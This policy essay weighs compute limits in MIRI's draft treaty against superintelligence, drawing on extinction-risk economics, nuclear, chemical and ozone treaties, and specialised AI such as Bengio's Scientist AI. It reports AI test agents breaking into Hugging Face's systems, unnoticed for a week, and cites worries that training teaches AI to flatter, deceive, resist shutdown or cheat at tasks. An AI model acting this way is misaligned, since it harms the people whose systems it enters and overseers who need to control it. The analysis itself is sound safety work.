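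Some researchers would reject every range in the table. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for research on the neural networks behind today's AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, a larger language model is just a better product, and a limit with a wide safety margin would block it without reducing the risk of superintelligence.

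The effect on the calculation depends on how likely one thinks it is that LeCun is right. At 80%, the immediate risk at 10²⁷ falls from 25% to 5%, which is still far too high if a crossing would kill everyone. At 99%, it falls to 0.25%, or 20 million expected deaths, and preventing half of all cancer deaths would make up for that in four years. So a sceptic has good reason to want a high limit only if they are very confident that LeCun is right.

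LeCun's view also creates a different problem for the treaty. The MIRI drafters expect that other approaches to AI, if they worked, would probably need far less compute than present ones, so superintelligence built that way might fit under either limit. Someone who doubts language models but still thinks superintelligence is possible should therefore worry less about the size of training runs and more about research into alternatives.

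### Would there be a warning?

Measured AI capability has risen fairly smoothly, by a little over one point a month on Epoch's Capabilities Index. If that continues, models won't suddenly become far more capable. Governments could let development continue, watch the index and halt it when models began to look dangerous. Users would get several more generations of better AI in the meantime.

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some trends look incremental, including METR's measurements of task length, but they argue that a smooth increase in a cause can have an abrupt effect, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to 0.99 new ones, 100,000 neutrons dwindle to about four after a thousand generations. If the average is 1.01, they grow to about two billion. AI research might behave similarly. If each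 improvement an AI makes to AI leads to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, progress dies down without human help, but if it leads to slightly more than one, progress speeds up by itself.

Setting the limit just below the point of danger would require a theory that predicts where that point is. Enrico Fermi's team had such a theory when it built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. The team built the reactor layer by layer, measured the neutrons as it grew, and worked out beforehand which layer would make the reaction sustain itself, so the sharp threshold didn't surprise them. AI researchers can roughly measure how much AI helps with their work, but they have no comparable theory of when that help would become self-sustaining. A better theory would justify a narrower margin between the limit and the point of danger.

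Yudkowsky and Soares write that thresholds aren't essential to their book's main claim, because slow progress toward an uncontrollable superintelligence would end just as badly. But thresholds matter a great deal to how far below the point of danger the limit should be. If danger came on slowly and visibly, governments could wait until they saw it. A reader who doubts that there are thresholds could therefore agree with the rest of the book and still prefer a higher limit.

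Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run a company that aims to automate work, criticise the book's evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). A hidden threshold is hard to disprove, since one can always say that it lies just beyond the newest model. But harmless models should still count as some evidence against it, and it's possible to work out how much.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no amount of compute is dangerous with present methods, and the other 50% is spread evenly over the four tenfold steps from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰. The first step then has a 12.5% chance of crossing the danger point. If developers reach 10²⁸ without trouble, the chance of any danger ahead falls from 50% to 33%. However, the chance that the next step crosses the danger point rises to about 17%, because there are fewer steps left where it could be. Years of safe progress would be good evidence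 that the doomsayers are wrong overall, but they wouldn't make the next step safer. This result assumes that any danger point lies below 10³⁰. If it could be at any amount of compute, safe steps would be more reassuring.

A warning is also useless if people notice it too late or ignore it. In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It later paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it released a more capable model. There was a warning and humans regained control, which both favour a narrower margin. But OpenAI took a week to realise what had happened, and under a limit just below the danger point, a week could be most of the breakout time.

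### How much risk would the benefits justify?

Economists have tried to work out how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. Charles Jones of Stanford imagines, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but also has some chance of killing everyone each year. Society should go on using it until

v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, then g / δ is 10, and people should keep using the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

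How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times as rich and the total risk of extinction would have reached one in three. Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster than this and that wellbeing has an upper limit. Under one standard version of this assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

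If the yearly risk is 2%, then g / δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should stop immediately under either assumption. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", but they fall well within the range of expert disagreement, and which one we pick determines whether society should use the AI for decades or not at all.

Jones also considers a one-time risk that people take when they first use the AI. The table shows the highest risk at which using the AI is still better than going without it. A higher γ means that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer.

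| How fast extra money loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the last two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money, but longer lives justify a much larger one. If AI will either kill a person or let them live to 200 instead of 100, they are risking years of life to gain more, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does.

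Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people would disagree and accept less risk. His model also has no option to wait until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds that option, and a 2025 correction to the code shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

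The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much more permissive answer by counting years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would find ways to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if

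(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Accepting a 97% risk wouldn't be wise if waiting could reduce it, and Bostrom's fuller models allow for this. About 62 million people die every year, roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety progress is slow but still worth waiting for, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

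These results leave out future generations. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the question of how to minimise the risk of extinction. In the comments on the paper, he adds that he wouldn't argue that considering only people alive now is the correct approach. Someone who cares about the billions of people who might live later would accept only a risk much lower than 97%.

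Neither economic model directly gives the right width for a safety margin, because in both, people who take the risk also get the reward. Under a treaty that banned superintelligence but set its limit just below the danger point, people would take some of the risk without getting superintelligence. Their only reward would be the extra benefit from models that a lower limit would have banned. If those models could halve the death rate, Jones's figures would justify a considerable risk. If they were mainly better at writing software, the figures in his first column would fit better, and even those are based on the economy growing by 10% a year.

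How much risk is acceptable depends on the benefit. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will soon die without it. Olle Häggström, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, even though 1% is far below the risk that Bostrom's patient accepts. The benefit of a better chatbot is closer to saving five minutes, while the benefit of a cure for cancer is closer to the patient's chance of survival.

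Jones's percentages can still give a rough upper bound on the limit. If the danger point is between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, a 4.9% chance of crossing it corresponds to a limit of about 1.6 × 10²⁶, and a 29% chance to about 1.4 × 10²⁷. If the limit has to last until methods are a hundred times better, these fall to 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. The lower figure is close to the limit in the MIRI draft, so someone who accepts the assumed range and thinks a crossing would be fatal could support MIRI's limit without being extremely averse to risk.

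Bostrom himself recommends nearly the opposite of a wide margin. He would often have developers move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. This assumes that an AGI isn't dangerous while its developers are studying it, and that they are in a position to wait. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time, and if an AGI did something similar, the pause would come too late.

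### Raising the limit in steps

Governments could also start with a low limit and raise it whenever tests showed that models at the current limit were safe. In the worked example, raising the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ without tests adds 25% to the immediate risk. If tests caught nine out of ten dangerous models before they did harm, the same step would add only 2.5%. If such tests existed, it would be hard to justify keeping a wide margin permanently.

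Bostrom models a weaker kind of test, in which a system's chance of failing each time equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If the tests are independent and nobody changes the system between them, a system with a 10% risk would pass five in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. Five passes would be good evidence that a system's risk wasn't as high as 95%, but weak evidence that it was 10% rather than 20%. Bostrom finds that even such tests improve decisions, because developers can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. But he warns that this only works if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

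A limit can start well below the point of danger and still be raised in steps. Raising a limit is much easier than lowering it, because lowering it means taking away models that people already use, and nobody can withdraw a model whose parameters are public. The *International Agreement* would let governments change its limits later. However, its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, which is much more than a good test result for one model. The main disagreement is over what kind of evidence should be enough to raise the limit.

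Going slowly has risks of its own. Bostrom warns that a pause governments present as temporary could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Chips and methods could also keep improving while the limit stayed low, so that capability would jump when governments raised it. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years. MIRI's restrictions on research and chip production are partly meant to prevent this, but if progress continued despite them, one large increase after a long wait would be more dangerous than several small ones.

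The first increase, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, would probably be the safest, because more capable models already exist. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a developer in late 2026 could match Grok-3, released in early 2025, with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore probably be less capable than one people have used for nearly two years. Protein designers could then train models with ten times the compute that the MIRI draft allows without an exception. But at the same rate, developers could match Grok-3 with 10²⁵ FLOP within about two years, and governments would have to decide by then whether to lower the limit again.

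## How did earlier treaties separate useful from forbidden technology?

Governments have often banned a weapon or a pollutant and left related technology in use. Under the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, most countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept the right to nuclear power. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* models its preamble on that treaty, and says that precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they would work for AI. How much a ban restricted useful technology depended largely on where negotiators could set the boundary between what was allowed and what was forbidden.

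### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives for mining and construction. The American programme, Plowshare, had plans for open-pit mines and dams, according to the Nevada National Security Site's *Plowshare Program* (2023). In 1967 it set off a 29-kiloton device in New Mexico, about twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, to get more natural gas out of the rock. The Soviet Union went much further, with 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, according to *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998). More than half either made caverns in salt for storing gas condensate, a liquid that comes up with natural gas, or sent shock waves through the earth so that geologists could map its deep layers.

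Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons a share of any benefits from peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excluded research costs. Hardly any countries showed interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, sent one fact-finding mission, to Egypt in 1976. It never received a request for an explosion, according to the IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995).

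A nuclear explosive that can dig a canal can also be used as a bomb. India exploded such a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. There is "no essential distinction" between the two technologies, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, which covers the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1976. The treaty therefore used location to separate peaceful explosions from weapons tests. Any underground explosion outside the official weapons test sites counted as peaceful, and no single one could exceed 150 kilotons. Weapons tests had the same limit, so a country couldn't get around it by calling a large test a mining project. Each side had to announce explosions above 35 kilotons about six months ahead, and the other could ask to inspect the site or measure how fast the shock wave moved through the ground.

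Negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gave up on separating peaceful nuclear explosions from weapons tests. The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China fought almost alone for an exception for peaceful explosions. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes China's ambassador as saying that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology".

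Iran proposed a compromise that would let a country carry out a peaceful explosion if it demonstrated a real benefit and four fifths of the treaty's members agreed. Several governments liked this because they assumed nobody would ever meet the conditions. But opponents pointed out that even if nobody used the exception, weapons laboratories could set up teams to design an explosive with no military value, and their work would be nuclear weapons research under another name. China eventually accepted a ban that the members could lift only by consensus at a review conference and again at an amendment conference. The U.S. government's analysis of that provision, *Article VIII*, says the United States knows of no way to keep peaceful explosions from having military benefits. The treaty was still not in force in April 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear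 Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

The two countries gave up very little under the ban, because both had already abandoned their programmes after environmental worries and few economic gains. In 1985, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had noted that the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions "have not been demonstrated". Some advocates still claim that nuclear explosives would be the cheapest way to do very large engineering projects, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, but no country is moving to resume such a programme.

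Coding assistants are about as hard to separate from AI research tools as mining explosives are from bombs, but banning coding assistants would do far more harm because people already use them every day. The objection to Iran's proposal also applies to the exceptions in the MIRI draft. A company allowed to train one very large medical model would have a legal reason to keep a team that knows how to train very large models.

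### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90%. Enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

Suppose we start with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. If we remove 825 atoms of uranium-238, 175 atoms remain and 4% of them are uranium-235, which is enriched enough for a reactor. If we remove another 167, only 8 atoms remain and 7 of them are uranium-235, which is close to weapons grade. We removed more than four fifths of those uranium-238 atoms to make the reactor fuel.

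Real centrifuges also lose some uranium-235 in the waste. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, and the operator reuses whatever is left over from later stages, the formula gives these results:

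| Uranium-235 | Main civilian use | Share of the work toward 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Power reactors | 73% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 92% |
| 60% | Almost none | 98% |

A country with enough reactor fuel can therefore make a bomb quite quickly, even if it has never enriched uranium beyond what a reactor needs. So the 2015 agreement between Iran and six major powers limited how much enriched uranium Iran could keep, as well as how far it could enrich it. Iran could enrich uranium up to 3.67%, keep up to 300 kilograms of it as uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process), and use up to 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge for enrichment.

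The aim was to lengthen breakout time to about a year. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which takes about 5,400 units of work to produce at 90% from natural uranium. If each centrifuge does 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The permitted stockpile would save Iran about 940 units, so

breakout time = (5,400 − 940) / 4,550 ≈ 1 year

With four times the stockpile, the same centrifuges could have made enough material for a bomb in about four months. American officials estimated that it would have taken two or three months before the agreement, when Iran had more centrifuges and more enriched uranium.

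Iran gave up few civilian benefits because its power reactor ran on Russian fuel and it could import fuel for the Tehran research reactor, which makes medical isotopes. Other countries had already found that many research reactors could run on less enriched uranium after some redesign. The NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000) notes that many research reactors were giving up highly enriched fuel. It also reaffirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which helps explain why Iran wouldn't accept a ban on all enrichment.

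The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran started exceeding its limits the next year. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched a little further. The limits had given governments time to react to a violation, but did not ensure that they would agree on a response.

In the MIRI draft, the limit on chips outside monitored facilities works much like the cap on centrifuges. Existing frontier models are more like the uranium stockpile, because a violator who had them wouldn't have to repeat the work that went into them. But a government could hand over a model's parameters and keep a copy, whereas Iran no longer had the roughly 11 tonnes of enriched uranium it shipped to Russia.

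### Chemical weapons

Ink makers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint pens, but it is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. Banning it would have hurt the ink makers, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, based the treaty's ban on purpose. A toxic chemical or its precursor counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. An ink factory can therefore legally keep a drum of thiodiglycol that would be illegal in an army's weapons plant.

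Inspectors can't verify every factory owner's intentions, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may have no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes precursors such as thiodiglycol, which a factory must generally declare above one tonne a year, and it can expect inspections above ten. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A factory must declare these above 30 tonnes a year and is open to inspection above 200.

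Chlorine isn't on any of the lists because the world uses too much of it, partly to disinfect drinking water. The purpose rule still makes it illegal to use chlorine as a weapon, but the rule didn't prevent a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma. International investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town and killed 43 people.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, industry lost little except the time spent on declarations and inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 1998 American law that put these duties on private companies as a precedent for regulating AI developers. It also reports that the convention's members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

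The lists would be easier to copy for AI than the purpose rule, and the compute thresholds in MIRI's draft already work in a similar way. A purpose rule works for chemicals because the danger comes from what someone intends to do with them. Thiodiglycol, for example, becomes mustard gas only if someone converts it. But a company could train an AI model purely to help accountants and still lose control of it. The MIRI drafters see the same weakness in the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. That wording wouldn't stop anyone from accidentally making a laser that blinds people, and the drafters want a treaty that prevents accidental superintelligence too.

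In chemistry, quantity can also be evidence of purpose. If an ink factory buys ten times as much thiodiglycol as its ink requires, there is reason to suspect that it has another use for the chemical. The amount of compute doesn't similarly indicate what a model is for.

### Ozone-depleting substances

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and cleaned electronics. They didn't catch fire or poison people, but their chlorine destroyed the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. As substitutes appeared, they agreed to deeper cuts. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and rich countries paid into a fund to help them.

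A country could apply for an exemption to keep using CFCs for an essential purpose. The use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, with no feasible substitute. Asthma inhalers were the main example, because drug companies had to redesign them and test the new versions on patients. Americans could buy the last CFC inhalers until the end of 2013, seventeen years after the general ban. People with asthma never had to go without treatment, but some paid more after the switch because the new inhalers were under patent, while the old ones had cheap generic versions.

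These exemptions were fairly safe because ozone damage builds up gradually. The CFCs in inhalers delayed the ozone layer's recovery a little, and governments could correct a bad decision the following year. But exempting a dangerous AI training run might be a mistake that nobody could correct. An AI exemption would therefore need much stronger evidence of safety than the inhaler exemptions did, even if patients needed the AI just as much.

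More money is also at stake with AI than with CFCs. Scher puts the market for CFCs in the 1980s at around $10 billion and compares it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. This exaggerates the difference, because a company's value isn't comparable with a market's yearly sales. Nvidia's sales were about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, which is still thirteen times Scher's figure for CFCs before adjusting for inflation. Nvidia also makes only part of what an AI company needs, so the industry's total sales are larger.

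### Limits below what already exists

MIRI cites two treaties in support of numerical limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers capped the size of their warships and agreed to scrap dozens of large ones. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons. Both had carried out many larger tests in the previous decade, according to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. So governments have accepted limits below what they could already do, as MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require.

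Countries kept competing within the treaties' limits. Navies built cruisers up to the new limit of 10,000 tons. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed, and carriers turned out to matter more than battleships in the next war. The superpowers kept designing new warheads with tests below the 150-kiloton limit. AI developers under a compute limit would likewise put their effort into better methods.

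### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear negotiators could base their limits on physics. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium sustains a chain reaction at about 50 kilograms, and designers need much less if they surround it with material that reflects neutrons. The negotiators of the Iran agreement knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required, so they could choose a breakout time (the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb) of a year and calculate how many centrifuges to allow. Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, so any breakout time in an AI treaty would be partly a guess.

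Violations of the older treaties also left physical traces. In early 2023, inspectors found uranium particles enriched to almost 84% at an Iranian plant that had declared enrichment to only 60%. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that the concentration of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped.

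Even physical traces can be hard to interpret. American officials suspected for years that Soviet tests exceeded the 1974 treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, partly because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made explosions there seem larger. The treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. AI leaves fewer traces. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but neither shows what its chips are calculating. A better training algorithm leaves no trace until someone uses it.

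Scher also points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and that people already regarded nuclear and chemical weapons as dangerous when they negotiated over them. Scher sees another difference as favouring an AI treaty. A government has a reason to cheat on a nuclear treaty because the weapons give it an advantage over rivals, but it would have less reason to secretly build a superintelligence that it believed nobody could control.

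The older treaties could also survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, then left and built them too. The MIRI drafters still credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but they don't think a ban on superintelligence could survive even one such failure.

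## Could specialised AI supply the benefits instead?

A ban on superintelligence has to be strict if a single failure would defeat it. Governments would accept a strict ban more readily if safer kinds of AI could give people most of what they want. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist, but it can't write an email or plan a crime. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst danger comes from a combination of properties, and that we could keep nearly all the benefits by building systems that lack at least one of them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute but wrote the essay in his own name.

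### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre uses "autonomy" to mean that a system can carry out long tasks or important actions without much human oversight. Generality means it can do many kinds of work, including work its developers never trained it for. Intelligence means it matches human experts at whatever it does best. In his examples, a self-driving car is strong in autonomy, GPT-4 in generality and AlphaFold in intelligence. He uses "AGI" for a system that is strong in all three.

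His rules become stricter with each property:

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | In some cases, an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch nobody can remove |
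| All three, and above the compute caps | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. Anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three properties would also be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. Systems lacking one of the properties would fall under ordinary liability. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

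Some products would face stricter rules than his examples suggest. A car that drives better than people is intelligent as well as autonomous, so its maker would have to register it. The best coding agents of late 2026 can work for hours without help, handle many kinds of task and match experts at programming. They probably count as strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a company would need the government's approval before training the next one.

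### Caps on training and running

The chapter *How to not build AGI* in the online version of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and governments could adjust the caps later. The training cap is a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft and about twice the compute used to train Grok-3. When Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, he believed no model had yet reached it.

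He intends the caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI that could do serious damage, and he relies on liability and licensing for that. But if the danger point could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, as in the earlier example, his training cap would carry a 25% risk on the first day.

The running cap is also loose. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each one, so the cap would allow

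10²⁰ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second

A million copies sharing this computing power could each produce 500 tokens per second, more than a hundred times the speed of human speech. Even if the chips ran at a tenth of their rated speed, each copy would still be more than ten times as fast as people talk. This is close to what Dario Amodei describes, millions of copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed, which is much of what Aguirre wants to prevent.

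Aguirre counts compute more strictly than MIRI does. If one model is trained on text generated by another, he adds the training compute of both. DeepSeek's small copy of R1 took less than 10²¹ FLOP to train, but he would count it as more than 4 × 10²⁴, because R1 took that much. This would close a gap in MIRI's limits if inspectors could tell where the training text came from. It would also make compliance harder for the insurance firm that adapts a general model to its own claims, because the original model's compute would count towards the firm's version. The firm would probably still be within a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would often exceed one of 10²⁴.

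### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and a dozen colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have general intelligence but no goals. It would explain and predict, and researchers could use it to generate hypotheses or to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

Suppose a drug company claims that its new pill cures migraines. An ordinary language model learns to imitate such claims. Before training a Scientist AI, its developers would record only that the company made the claim, and would treat "the pill cures migraines" as a separate statement that might be false. The system would then look for possible explanations for the claim, such as that the pill works or that the company is exaggerating to sell more of it. It would give each explanation a probability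 based on all the evidence in its data.

The training would also never reward the system for what happens after it answers. Companies now reward chatbots for answers that people like, which can teach the chatbots to flatter. Bengio worries that similar training could teach a more capable system to deceive people or resist being shut down. A separate program that people could inspect would carry out any actions a Scientist AI needed, such as searching the web. The Scientist AI would first estimate the chance of harm, and the program would stop if that chance was too high.

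Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that this would be safe. They consider disasters that require many coordinated errors. Say a harmful plan works only if the system wrongly approves 20 separate steps, and it makes each mistake by accident one time in ten. If the mistakes are independent, all 20 will happen together once in 10²⁰ attempts. But if they have a common cause, such as a hidden goal, they could easily all happen together. So the argument has to show that training is unlikely to create such a cause. The central result is

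P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous systems among randomly chosen systems that do equally well on the training objective, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from how the paper defines C and R, so the safety case depends on whether both are small. Nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in the training would favour dangerous systems, but they acknowledge that the training could favour some by accident. They leave out misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of any agent built around the system. They also specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

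A full Scientist AI doesn't exist yet. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, and its immediate aim was a guardrail to attach to other companies' models (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). One of its vice-presidents said only that "maybe" it would eventually have an alternative to ChatGPT. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. Bengio came to expect trouble sooner after AI agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. He says in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals, such as showing that a different kind of training can produce AI that doesn't cheat at its tasks.

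The MIRI draft might also forbid a Scientist AI, which would be a general model. A capable one would probably take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and even at a smaller scale, inspectors might classify the new training method as restricted research. A ban meant to allow Bengio's approach would need an exception for it.

### What specialised systems have achieved

Some AI systems that do only one kind of work are already very good at it. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, and DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which could have performed at most 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Training a rival system, RoseTTAFold, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations,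 or about $10,000 of computing, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023).

Weather forecasters have had similar success. In 2023 DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas the conventional method needed a supercomputer. DeepMind trained it for about four weeks on 32 chips, each capable of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

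32 × (2.75 × 10¹⁴) × (2.4 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

In medicine, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women tested AI that helps radiologists read breast scans. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. A trial in Taiwan tested AI that reads heart recordings and warns doctors about patients at high risk. Among nearly 16,000 patients, the AI reduced deaths within 90 days from 4.3% to 3.6%. The makers haven't published the training compute for either system, but it was probably tiny. For comparison, training ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising images, takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

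Self-driving cars have had good results too. Waymo's researchers found that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The study covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo hasn't published its training compute either.

| System | Work it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
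| ResNet-50 | Recognises images | about 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0003% |
| RoseTTAFold | Predicts protein shapes | at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% |
| ProtBERT | Learns patterns in protein sequences | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.6% |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts protein shapes | at most 7.5 × 10²¹ | 0.75% |
| GraphCast | Forecasts weather | at most 2 × 10²² | 2% |
| ESM3 | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 107% |

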